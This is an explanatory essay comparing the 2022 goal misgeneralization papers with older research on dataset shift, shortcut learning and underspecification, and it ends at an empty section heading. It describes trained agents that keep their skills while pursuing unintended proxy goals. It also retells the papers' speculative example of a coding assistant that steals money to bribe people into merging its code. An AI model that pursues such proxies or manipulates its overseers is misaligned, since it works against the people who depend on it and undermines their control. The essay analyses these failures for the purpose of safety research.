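# How the early goal misgeneralization papers cited dataset-shift research, and how that field received them

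## The two papers and the older study of dataset shift

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and two papers established it in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the failure in agents they had trained to play simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind widened the definition to cover any learning system and added new examples, including one from a large language model.

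By then, other researchers had spent years studying the broader problem of models that do well on the data they learned from and badly on data that differ. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call such a difference dataset shift, and they have names for several ways a model can fail under it. How much the two papers added to that work is disputed, and following the dispute requires some familiarity with the terms used in both the papers and the older research.

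### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing actions based on observations; in deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes it. Some actions bring a reward, a number meant to track what the designers want, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. After training, the designers can place the agent in a test environment, which may differ from the training environments. During testing, the network no longer changes, and the reward serves only as a score.

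CoinRun is a platform game in Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates many levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few. The agent starts at the left of the level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns the reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels over 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies as well as before, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when they happened to bump into it on the way.

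The reward in this experiment was correct, and no agent ever earned anything for touching the right-hand wall. But as long as the coin sat beside the wall, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" required the same moves, so an agent pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Because the reward was correct, this case differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by exploiting the mistake. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, scored poorly once the coin had moved.

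The team used the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that best describes what an agent does, regardless of what its training rewarded. For these agents it was something like "reach the end of the level". The term describes only behavior. Shah and colleagues likewise note that their own definition does not require a model to represent a goal internally, let alone desire to reach it.

Agents can also fail at CoinRun by dying or getting stuck. The team counted these cases separately as capability generalization failures, in which a system stops acting competently in a new situation. They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels, and tested them all with the coin placed at random. The larger that share was, the less often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2 percent of training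 levels cut the frequency of this failure to roughly a third. In this game, a fairly small amount of variety in training prevents much of the problem, provided the designer knows in advance what to vary.

### What dataset shift means

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a cow. Write X for the photograph and Y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of photograph and label, and it splits into two factors:

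P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Here P(X) describes which photographs appear and how often, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is, given the photograph. Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is any difference in P(X,Y) between training and use, such as when a classifier trained on farm photographs has to sort holiday snapshots. Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well despite such a shift.

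Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The holiday snapshots contain more beaches and fewer meadows, but a cow on a beach is still labeled a cow. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. If a bank predicts defaults from income and debt, a recession causes concept shift because applicants with the same income and debt become more likely to default.

Most of the problems start with what the model has learned, which neither definition mentions. In farm photographs, cows usually appear with grass. This correlation is spurious because grass predicts the label in training but does not make an animal a cow, so the prediction fails on a beach. A model shows shortcut learning if it relies on the grass because grass is easier to detect than the animal's shape. It may still be very accurate on other farm photographs, so the usual test on held-out data will not expose the problem.

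The example of grass and cows can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on how X is defined. If X is the whole photograph, the correct label for each photograph stays the same, so the shift is covariate. If X is only the presence of grass, the probability of a cow given grass changes from farm to beach, so the shift is concept shift. Arguments over which older category a new failure belongs to can stall over how to define X.

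Underspecification means that the training data do not determine which of several solutions training will produce. A classifier that relies on shape and one that relies on grass, for example, fit the farm photographs equally well. Shah and colleagues base their general account of misgeneralization on this situation. They consider two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to settle on some solutions before others.

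Invariant prediction is a proposed remedy. The designer collects data from several training environments, such as farms, beaches and mountain roads, and looks for relations that hold in all of them, in the hope that these are causal. Grass predicts cows well on farms but badly on beaches, so the method discards it and keeps the animal's shape, which predicts cows everywhere. Formally, the aim is for the model to extract features Φ(X) from X such that P(Y|Φ(X)) is the same in every environment e. The method depends on training environments that differ in the right respects. If every photograph comes from a farm, the method has no grounds for discarding grass.

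Research on these problems is older than the present generation of neural networks. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed covariate shift in 2000 and proposed weighting training examples unequally to correct for it. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the landmark collection that Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence edited for MIT Press in 2009, brought together under one name work that had gone by several. In computer vision, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros compared popular image collections in 2011 and found that a system trained to recognize objects in one collection often did much worse on another. Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, also in computer vision, used the cow example in 2018 to illustrate how recognition fails against unfamiliar backgrounds.

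The causal line of research began in statistics, where Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen set out invariant prediction in 2016. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2019 with a training method called invariant risk minimization. The terms "shortcut learning" and "underspecification" came into wide use only in 2020, through papers by Robert Geirhos and colleagues and by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, about a year or less before the CoinRun result appeared.

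CoinRun fits this vocabulary fairly well. If X is the image on the screen and Y is the best action, the relation between them stays roughly fixed when the coin moves, because the coin still gives reward. P(X) changes, because no training level had a coin halfway along. Running right is a shortcut, the link between the wall and the reward is a spurious correlation, and the training levels underspecify the policy.

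An agent's influence over its own data fits less easily into the dataset-shift framework. Its actions affect which images it sees next, so the distribution of its inputs depends on its policy as well as on whoever designed the level. An agent with the wrong goal can take hundreds of well-chosen actions toward it, whereas a classifier that mistakes a cow on a beach for a boat makes a single error.

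### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

The CoinRun work began at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a program where small teams do AI safety research. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey carried it out, with guidance from Rohin Shah of DeepMind and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Their preprint, posted on 28 May 2021, described "objective robustness failures", a phrase Hubinger had introduced the year before in a post on alignment terminology. The preprint did not contain the term "goal misgeneralization".

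Two months later, on 23 July 2021, the work appeared as a poster at a workshop that drew researchers from the older field. This was *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the discipline's main conferences. Its organizers had asked for research on out-of-distribution generalization, benchmarks for distribution shift and models that learn causal mechanisms. Other posters dealt with prediction under covariate shift, robustness to spurious correlations and invariant risk minimization. The CoinRun poster was one of dozens, so its inclusion doesn't show that many of these specialists read it. One of the organizers, Dan Hendrycks, did later comment on drafts of the paper.

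Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey already claimed novelty in their workshop abstract, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which had the same title as the preprint. They described a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure and offered its "first explicit empirical demonstrations". They distinguished it from the usual problems in the robustness literature, which they said involve agents that simply fail to do anything useful.

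In 2022 the team revised the paper and gave it a new title and a new central term, "goal misgeneralization". Shah had proposed the term, and the team thanked him for it in the revised paper. They also cited, as forthcoming, the DeepMind paper in which Shah and his coauthors planned to use it. The revised paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML, held from 17 to 23 July 2022, more than two months before the DeepMind paper came out on 4 October. A reader who goes by dates alone will wrongly conclude that the DeepMind paper borrowed the term from the revised paper.

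The list of authors also changed. The proceedings name Langosco Di Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger. Krueger had worked directly on out-of-distribution generalization, as first author of a paper on risk extrapolation, a method that, like invariant risk minimization, compares several training environments. Laurent Orseau ran an additional experiment but joined after ICML's deadline for naming authors, so Orseau appears only on the version on the preprint server arXiv. The team kept revising that version until 9 January 2023, so a statement about what "the paper" cites or claims can be true of one version and false of another.

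At DeepMind, Shah and colleagues posted their paper on 4 October 2022 and revised it on 2 November. They credited the CoinRun team's work and found that more varied training on the same game prevented the failure. On 7 October, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) summarized the paper for general readers in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* and invited them to add examples to a public spreadsheet.

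The new name changed how the failure sounded more than how researchers classified it. Under both names, the CoinRun team presented it as a type of out-of-distribution failure, and Shah and colleagues called goal misgeneralization "a strict subset of generalization failures". So neither team claimed to have found something outside the scope of dataset-shift research. They may have identified a distinct failure within that scope that earlier researchers had not isolated, or they may have renamed what those researchers already knew as a spurious correlation or a shortcut. Which of these is right depends largely on whether it matters, for explaining or preventing a failure, that the system stays competent while it goes wrong.

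## The authors' case that goal misgeneralization is a distinct failure

Both teams argued that goal misgeneralization needed its own name because an agent that breaks down and an agent that skillfully does the wrong thing fail for different reasons and can do different amounts of damage. They also argued that earlier researchers had not separated these cases.

### The claims to be first

In the abstract of the ICML paper, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues repeated their workshop claim to be first, this time describing their results as "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization". In the body they added that this failure "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". That statement could be true even if someone had trained a similar agent and described it in print years before, as long as the failure was not the paper's main subject. In the 2021 preprint, the team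 had acknowledged that practitioners of deep reinforcement learning may generally know that such failures can happen, but said that a discussion of them as a separate category was missing.

Shah and colleagues claimed more narrowly that they were applying the "lens" of goal misgeneralization "for the first time" to distribution shifts that an agent causes by its own behavior, and to language models that pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. This is a claim about interpretation, so an older example under another name would not refute it.

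A separate name is more useful if the failures have separate causes, and the CoinRun team began to show that they do. They listed two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since an agent that sees too little variety tends to memorize sequences of moves and then fail in other levels. Second, there must be a proxy, another reward function R′ that correlates with the intended reward R in training but not in the test environment. Even when both conditions hold, whether the agent learns the proxy depends on its inductive biases. The team expected agents to favor a proxy when it is simpler to detect than the real goal or gives reward more often along the way.

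On this account, training on varied level layouts helps the agent stay skilled in new levels, but only levels with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end give it a reason to prefer the coin to that end.

### Agents, devices and the ICML definition

To make "pursues the wrong goal" precise, the CoinRun team borrowed a framework from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can predict what a system will do from its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and they tend to use whichever works better. The curved path of a falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from the hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, a mechanical description would be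 a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation, which the CoinRun team adapted. The input is a trajectory τ, a record of what the policy did in one run. One hypothesis is that the policy is an "agent" in a special sense, meaning that it acts so as to maximize some reward function R. Since the observer does not know which R, they assign each candidate a prior probability η_agt(R), work out how likely a policy aiming at R would be to produce τ, and add up the results:

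p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The rival hypothesis is that the policy is a "device", a rule d that turns observations into actions without reference to any goal. The observer assigns priors to the possible rules and adds up in the same way:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

These sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization, according to the ICML definition, if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there. The low reward excludes policies that succeed, and the inequality excludes policies that merely flail. The observer can then estimate the behavioral objective by asking which reward functions best account for the trajectory:

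η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, which is small enough to compute both sums. They wrote rules to generate paths resembling each kind of failure, rather than training agents. A path imitating goal misgeneralization starts at a random square and takes the shortest route to a fixed square g, although the intended goal has moved elsewhere. A path imitating a capability generalization failure wanders at random for 50 steps, but if it meets the one route to g that the imagined agent has memorized, it follows that route.

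The reported scores are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing paths, the agent mixture scored 14.1 and the device mixture 30. For the incapable paths, the agent mixture scored 72 and the device mixture 69. If the logarithms are natural, as in the work of Orseau and colleagues, the gap of about 16 means that the agent mixture made the misgeneralizing paths several million times more probable than the device mixture did. The gap of 3 on the incapable paths favors the device mixture by only about 20 to 1. Choosing among four directions at random for 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the device mixture won there mainly because the agent mixture did slightly worse than guessing.

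So the definition sorted both cases as the team intended. But the team had scripted those cases to be clear, and a trained network's behavior may fall between them.

### Walls, mazes and keys

For the trained agents, which play from screen images, the team based their argument on behavior instead of computing the mixtures. They proposed a behavioral objective for each agent, then changed the environment and observed what the agent did. The pattern in each experiment held when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

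In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the wall there, or it might just be moving right. The team tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it passed through in all 114 cases, which supports "move right". The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. Maps of which pixels influenced the critic's estimates showed that the end wall played a large role. The critic had learned a different proxy, a location instead of a direction, so one goal does not describe the whole network even in this simple game.

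The team also trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region step by step. Performance improved on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so varying the training mazes corrected the behavior more slowly than in CoinRun.

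Another maze experiment set color against shape. In training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line. In testing, it met a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n=102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Position offered no clue, so the agent had to generalize from color or shape. Its choice was a failure only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals equally well. The team acknowledged this condition, calling the result goal misgeneralization "if" the agent was meant to collect lines.

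In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the reward. Collecting keys was a proxy that served the intended goal of opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing it when extra keys were no longer useful.

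An observer who saw only the scores could not tell most of these agents from agents that had got stuck. To show the difference, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues used the slides for their ICML talk to present a plain capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the CoinRun images and so corrupting what the agent saw. The comparison supports the descriptive part of their case well, which is that the same kind of agent can fail in two visibly different ways that a single test score does not distinguish.

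### DeepMind's definition and its extra requirement

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems outside reinforcement learning, so they based it on tasks instead of reward functions. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the model on a little more data. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.

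The ICML definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. A CoinRun agent that ran purposefully to the right but could not have reached a coin in midair would meet the definition, since it scores badly and seems to have a goal. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability generalization failure, because a change of goal would not have helped. They require the model to be capable of the intended task, which fits the intuition behind the term more closely but means they have to say what a capability is. When choosing examples, they also looked for a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum, so that they would not credit a model with a goal just because its behavior happened to match some description.

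Their first example, Monster Gridworld, is a game on a 14 by 14 grid. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. The team trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behavior in training. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not keep favoring shields after the monsters were gone.

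The researchers kept the same map and rules at test time but let the agent play for longer. The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters. It then shifted somewhat toward apples, so its behavior lay between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralized one.

Tree Gridworld has no boundary between training and testing, because the agent never stops learning. It earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. At first the agent chops so poorly that any improvement increases its reward. Once it chops well, it usually clears the whole grid, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. When the team set the regrowth rate on bare ground to zero, the agent chopped down every tree and could not recover. One could also describe this as an agent that had not finished learning.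 Calling it goal misgeneralization depends on choosing the moment of peak reward as the end of training.

The team designed those two games to produce the failure, but it also arose unintentionally in an agent from an earlier DeepMind project on cultural transmission, which studied how agents learn by following others. The agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often accompanied it and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too and kept losing points, even though its observations included the reward it had just received, which gave it the information it needed to notice the mistake. It still steered well around the many obstacles. When the researchers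 flipped its view vertically instead, it got stuck near the top of the map.

The example without reinforcement learning involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by first asking for their values. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question ("What's 6?") before giving the answer, although the prompt described a computer that answers once it knows all the values. Shah and colleagues interpreted the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

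Gopher clearly kept its ability to ask questions and do sums, apart from some arithmetic slips. But asking one question takes little skill, and copying the format of its examples explains the behavior about as well as a goal does. The anti-expert example is much stronger evidence, because following another agent through an obstacle course for a whole episode takes skill at every step. Shah and colleagues were unsure about another example, in which InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, explained how to steal from a grocery store. If the people who rated its answers during training had preferred such replies, the feedback was at fault and the case is not goal misgeneralization.

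### Whether competence makes the failure worse

The ICML paper argued briefly that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incapable agent poses only the risk of accidents. Shah and colleagues argued similarly that coherent behavior can have more impact and therefore do more harm. They imagined a programming assistant that learns to get people to click "merge" on its code and, once it is powerful enough, steals money to bribe them. They presented the story as speculative and quite implausible in its details.

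The CoinRun team cited *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) for the phrase about arbitrarily bad states. In that paper's mathematical model, resources are limited, a person values several features of the world, and an agent's objective covers only some of them. Under certain conditions, optimizing the incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The designers wrote that objective, so the result concerns misspecification. It should also apply to a goal learned through misgeneralization, but only if that goal leaves out something people value and the agent keeps optimizing it. A policy that runs to the right and stops barely meets either condition.

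*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides more direct support. It compares a policy that contains no information about its environment with a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images may rearrange the world to get the images it scores highly. Under the conditions of the paper's theorems, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. These theorems, too, assume that the designers specified the objective imperfectly. Random behavior is also not safe everywhere. A controller that starts acting at random in a chemical plant may cause harm.

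The harm done by the 2022 agents can be judged by the standard in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which treats an outcome as detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened with no agent. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else gains or loses any. An agent that runs past the coin therefore cannot do worse than one that stands still, and on average it will do better because it sometimes hits the coin by accident. So CoinRun, the leading example of goal misgeneralization, is no evidence that the failure is more harmful than a breakdown. The anti-expert experiment does provide some evidence, because following the anti-expert brought a clearly negative score, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have brought 0 or 1.

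The damage from each kind of failure also depends on how often it happens. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, where a model errs the same way each time, and variance, where its results differ between attempts. They treated bias as the sign of a model consistently pursuing a wrong goal. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer systems have since surpassed, and they did not build test environments in which pursuing a proxy leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended goal. Still, if the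 pattern holds, the incompetent failures that both teams treated as the lesser danger could cause much of the actual damage, even if the worst competent failures are more harmful.

### How far the distinction depends on the observer

The CoinRun team acknowledged that their formal definition is intractable in large environments. One way to compute the agent mixture is to train a new agent for every candidate reward function and record what each one does, which is infeasible for a game played from pixels, so the team never applied the formal test to CoinRun.

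The CoinRun agent might not pass this test. Orseau and colleagues analyzed a trajectory of a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. The device description scored much better than the agent description, with a negative log probability of 20.09 against 45.55 (lower is better), even though an observer might say that the system wants to avoid walls. "Move right, and jump when something is in the way" sounds like a rule of the same kind, and the permeable wall made that reading more plausible by showing that the agent was not heading for any particular place. But a rule that turns screen images into well-timed jumps past moving enemies would be long, which favors the agent description, as it does for the Go network.

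The answer would depend on which rules and goals the observer includes in the mixtures and how much prior weight each one gets. In the 20 by 20 grid, the devices could respond only to their last move and the type of cell directly ahead. No such rule can express "head for square g from anywhere", so the device hypothesis was at a disadvantage from the start. Orseau and colleagues themselves called the choice between agent and device "observer-relative" and held that every physical system can be described either way. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later proposed a measure based on how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. But the researcher still has to supply the goal or a set of possible goals.

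DeepMind's definition has a similar problem with capabilities. Shah and colleagues called their account of capability provisional, and in a worked example about booking flights they called the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny". In that example, an assistant learns from a customer's past choices how much she cares about price, stopovers and night flights. The customer, Alice, likes cheap daytime flights, but the assistant learns weights that fit her past choices while favoring expensive night flights, so it books the worst flight on offer. To show that the assistant was capable of doing better, the team assumed that someone could simply reset its three weights. A large network has no equivalent weights to reset. If tuning it takes a few examples, the network probably had the capability all along, but if tuning takes many thousands, it may be learning something new. Whether a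 failure counts as one of goals or of capabilities therefore depends on how much tuning the observer considers quick.

The categories can also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. It accepts the CoinRun team's distinction as a sensible description of behavior, but also points out that judging a target takes capabilities, because the agent has to understand whether and how it could reach it. An agent that is weak at this can choose a bad target, and so appear to have the wrong goal.

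The distinction is still not arbitrary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible in principle. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but very different ones in some other environment, training can produce an agent that remains capable but has the wrong goal. The proof assumes agents that optimize a utility function, so it cannot show that trained networks are such agents.

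Experiments can test for goal misgeneralization without summing over all possible goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the researchers checked that their agents performed well on levels where the intended goal and the proxy agree, then measured how much proxy reward the agents collected on levels where the two conflict. Low intended reward with high proxy reward suggests goal misgeneralization, while low scores on both suggest a breakdown in capability. Researchers must identify the right proxy before they can run this test.

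A claim that an agent is pursuing a particular proxy can also be proved wrong. If the CoinRun agents had stopped at the permeable wall, "move right" would have been the wrong description. Deciding which stable patterns count as goals leaves more room for judgment, and the two teams differed on it. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues thought it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, and gave this as a reason to study reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues were willing to say that an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background has the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. On that reading, goal misgeneralization includes some of the best-known examples of spurious correlation.

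## The case that it was already known under other names

The opposing case starts with a classifier that looks for snow instead of wolves. If that classifier has a misgeneralized goal, researchers had been documenting goal misgeneralization for years before the CoinRun experiment. The model learns a cue that matches the right answer in training, then follows that cue in use even when it no longer matches. On this view, the CoinRun agent is one more example, and dataset-shift research already had all the terms needed to describe it by 2020.

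The closest published version of this case predates both goal misgeneralization papers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of a single problem, and they acknowledged that the problem was not new. They listed earlier names for it, including learning under covariate shift, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The objection to CoinRun based on this and related work is a reconstruction of what a critic could argue, and so is the arithmetic about random coins below.

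### CoinRun as dataset shift

In CoinRun, only the distribution of levels changed between training and testing. The reward rule, the obstacles and the enemies stayed the same. Let X be a complete picture of a level, including the coin's position, and let Y be the reward that a given path through the level earns. P(Y|X) is then the same in training and testing while P(X) differs, which makes this a covariate shift.

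The same situation can also be described by a single feature, W, which equals 1 when the agent is at the right-hand end of the level and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin was always at that end, so P(reward | W = 1) was 1. In the test levels, it fell to roughly the chance that random placement had put the coin there. This change in the relation between the feature and the reward is concept shift.

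The coin predicts reward wherever the designers put it, but the end of the level predicts reward only in the training environment. Invariant prediction was designed for this pattern. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues accepted this when they suggested that learning invariant predictors across varied training environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward.

The covariate-shift description assumes that the agent sees the whole level, but the network receives only a 64 by 64 pixel image centered on the agent and has no memory of earlier images. When no coin is in view, the best move depends on where coins usually are. During training, an off-screen coin was always further to the right, whereas in the test levels the agent could already have passed it. So there is some concept shift even in the agent's own input, and an agent that ran past an off-screen coin made no avoidable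 mistake.

Off-screen coins are unlikely to explain the whole failure, though. The team compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference.

### Levels that never occurred in training

Shimodaira's remedy for covariate shift, importance weighting, shows what was missing from the training levels. Each training example x gets the weight

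w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

so that a kind of level twice as common in testing as in training counts double. The method works only if every kind of test level has some chance of appearing in training. In standard CoinRun, a level with the coin halfway along has no such chance. The denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Statisticians say that such a level lies outside the support of the training distribution. No reweighting of the 100,000 training levels could reveal whether the coin or the wall was earning the reward.

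Suppose instead that a share ε of the training levels has the coin at a random spot. Write p_end for the distribution of standard levels and p_rand for the distribution of levels with random coins, which is also the test distribution. Then

p_train(x) = (1 − ε) · p_end(x) + ε · p_rand(x)

w(x) = p_rand(x) / p_train(x) ≤ 1/ε

For a level whose coin is not at the end, p_end(x) is zero and the weight is exactly 1/ε. The weight is 50 if 2 percent of levels have random coins (ε = 0.02), and 10 if 10 percent do. At 2 percent, about 2,000 of 100,000 training levels would have to represent the entire test distribution. A weight of 50 makes estimates noisy, but it is finite. In theory, then, any positive share of levels with random coins makes it possible in principle to determine from the data what the reward is for, which is impossible if there are none.

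The team's runs with between 0 and 10 percent random coins fit this well. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels prevented about two thirds of the failures without any reweighting, and more randomization helped further. At 2 percent, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level on average, so even a slight incentive had a large effect once the levels contained the relevant information.

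Support may also explain why the maze was harder to fix. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin could be anywhere, so a small share of levels with randomly placed coins covered every kind of test level. In the maze, the team enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could be, but cheese never appeared outside that region during training, so the agents had to extrapolate. But the games differ in other ways too, and the team did not test the explanation directly by training maze agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a small share of the mazes.

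Dataset-shift theory explains when the failure could occur and much of what prevented it. It does not explain why the agents learned to run right rather than go for the coin, which would have earned the same reward in training.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

The older field had also studied that choice, under the name "underspecification". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution can behave very differently in use.

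Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate of infections, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives the same growth rate, 0.3 per day, as a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Such pairs fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

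The researchers built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, using data from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Many genetic variants nearly duplicate one another, so each model used a different selection from the same clusters of near-duplicates. The models did about equally well on British patients but varied far more on patients whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so models that did better on one group were only slightly more likely to do better on the other. In a series of tests on large networks, the researchers also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. They found signs of underspecification in every application they examined.

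D'Amour and colleagues distinguished this from what they called structural failure, in which the misleading cue does improve performance in training. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks may have reflected information that the rest of the picture did not contain, in which case the most accurate model on the training data would have had to use them. In CoinRun, an agent that goes for the coin does just as well in training, so its failure matches the other kind, which the researchers traced to a "lack of positivity", the causal-inference term for the missing support described above.

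Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues agreed with this diagnosis. They wrote that the training levels of CoinRun and the maze leave the link between state and reward underspecified, so the failure is unavoidable if the agent's inductive biases do not match what the designers want. They also compared the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from someone's behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown in 2016 that two different reward functions can explain the same behavior in every observed situation and still call for different behavior elsewhere.

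The CoinRun result differs in one way from the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. They recognized underspecification when models that differed only in arbitrary choices behaved differently after a shift, but CoinRun agents trained from different random starting points consistently ran to the right. The levels left the goal open, and the training method's biases led the agents to the same behavior each time. That makes CoinRun an unusually consistent case of a known cause, and it gives some support to the CoinRun team's interest in which proxies agents tend to favor.

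The outcomes also differed in kind. A gene model that transfers badly is simply inaccurate, and none of the 1,000 models failed the way an agent does when it clears every obstacle but goes to the wrong place.

### Agents that relied on the wrong cue

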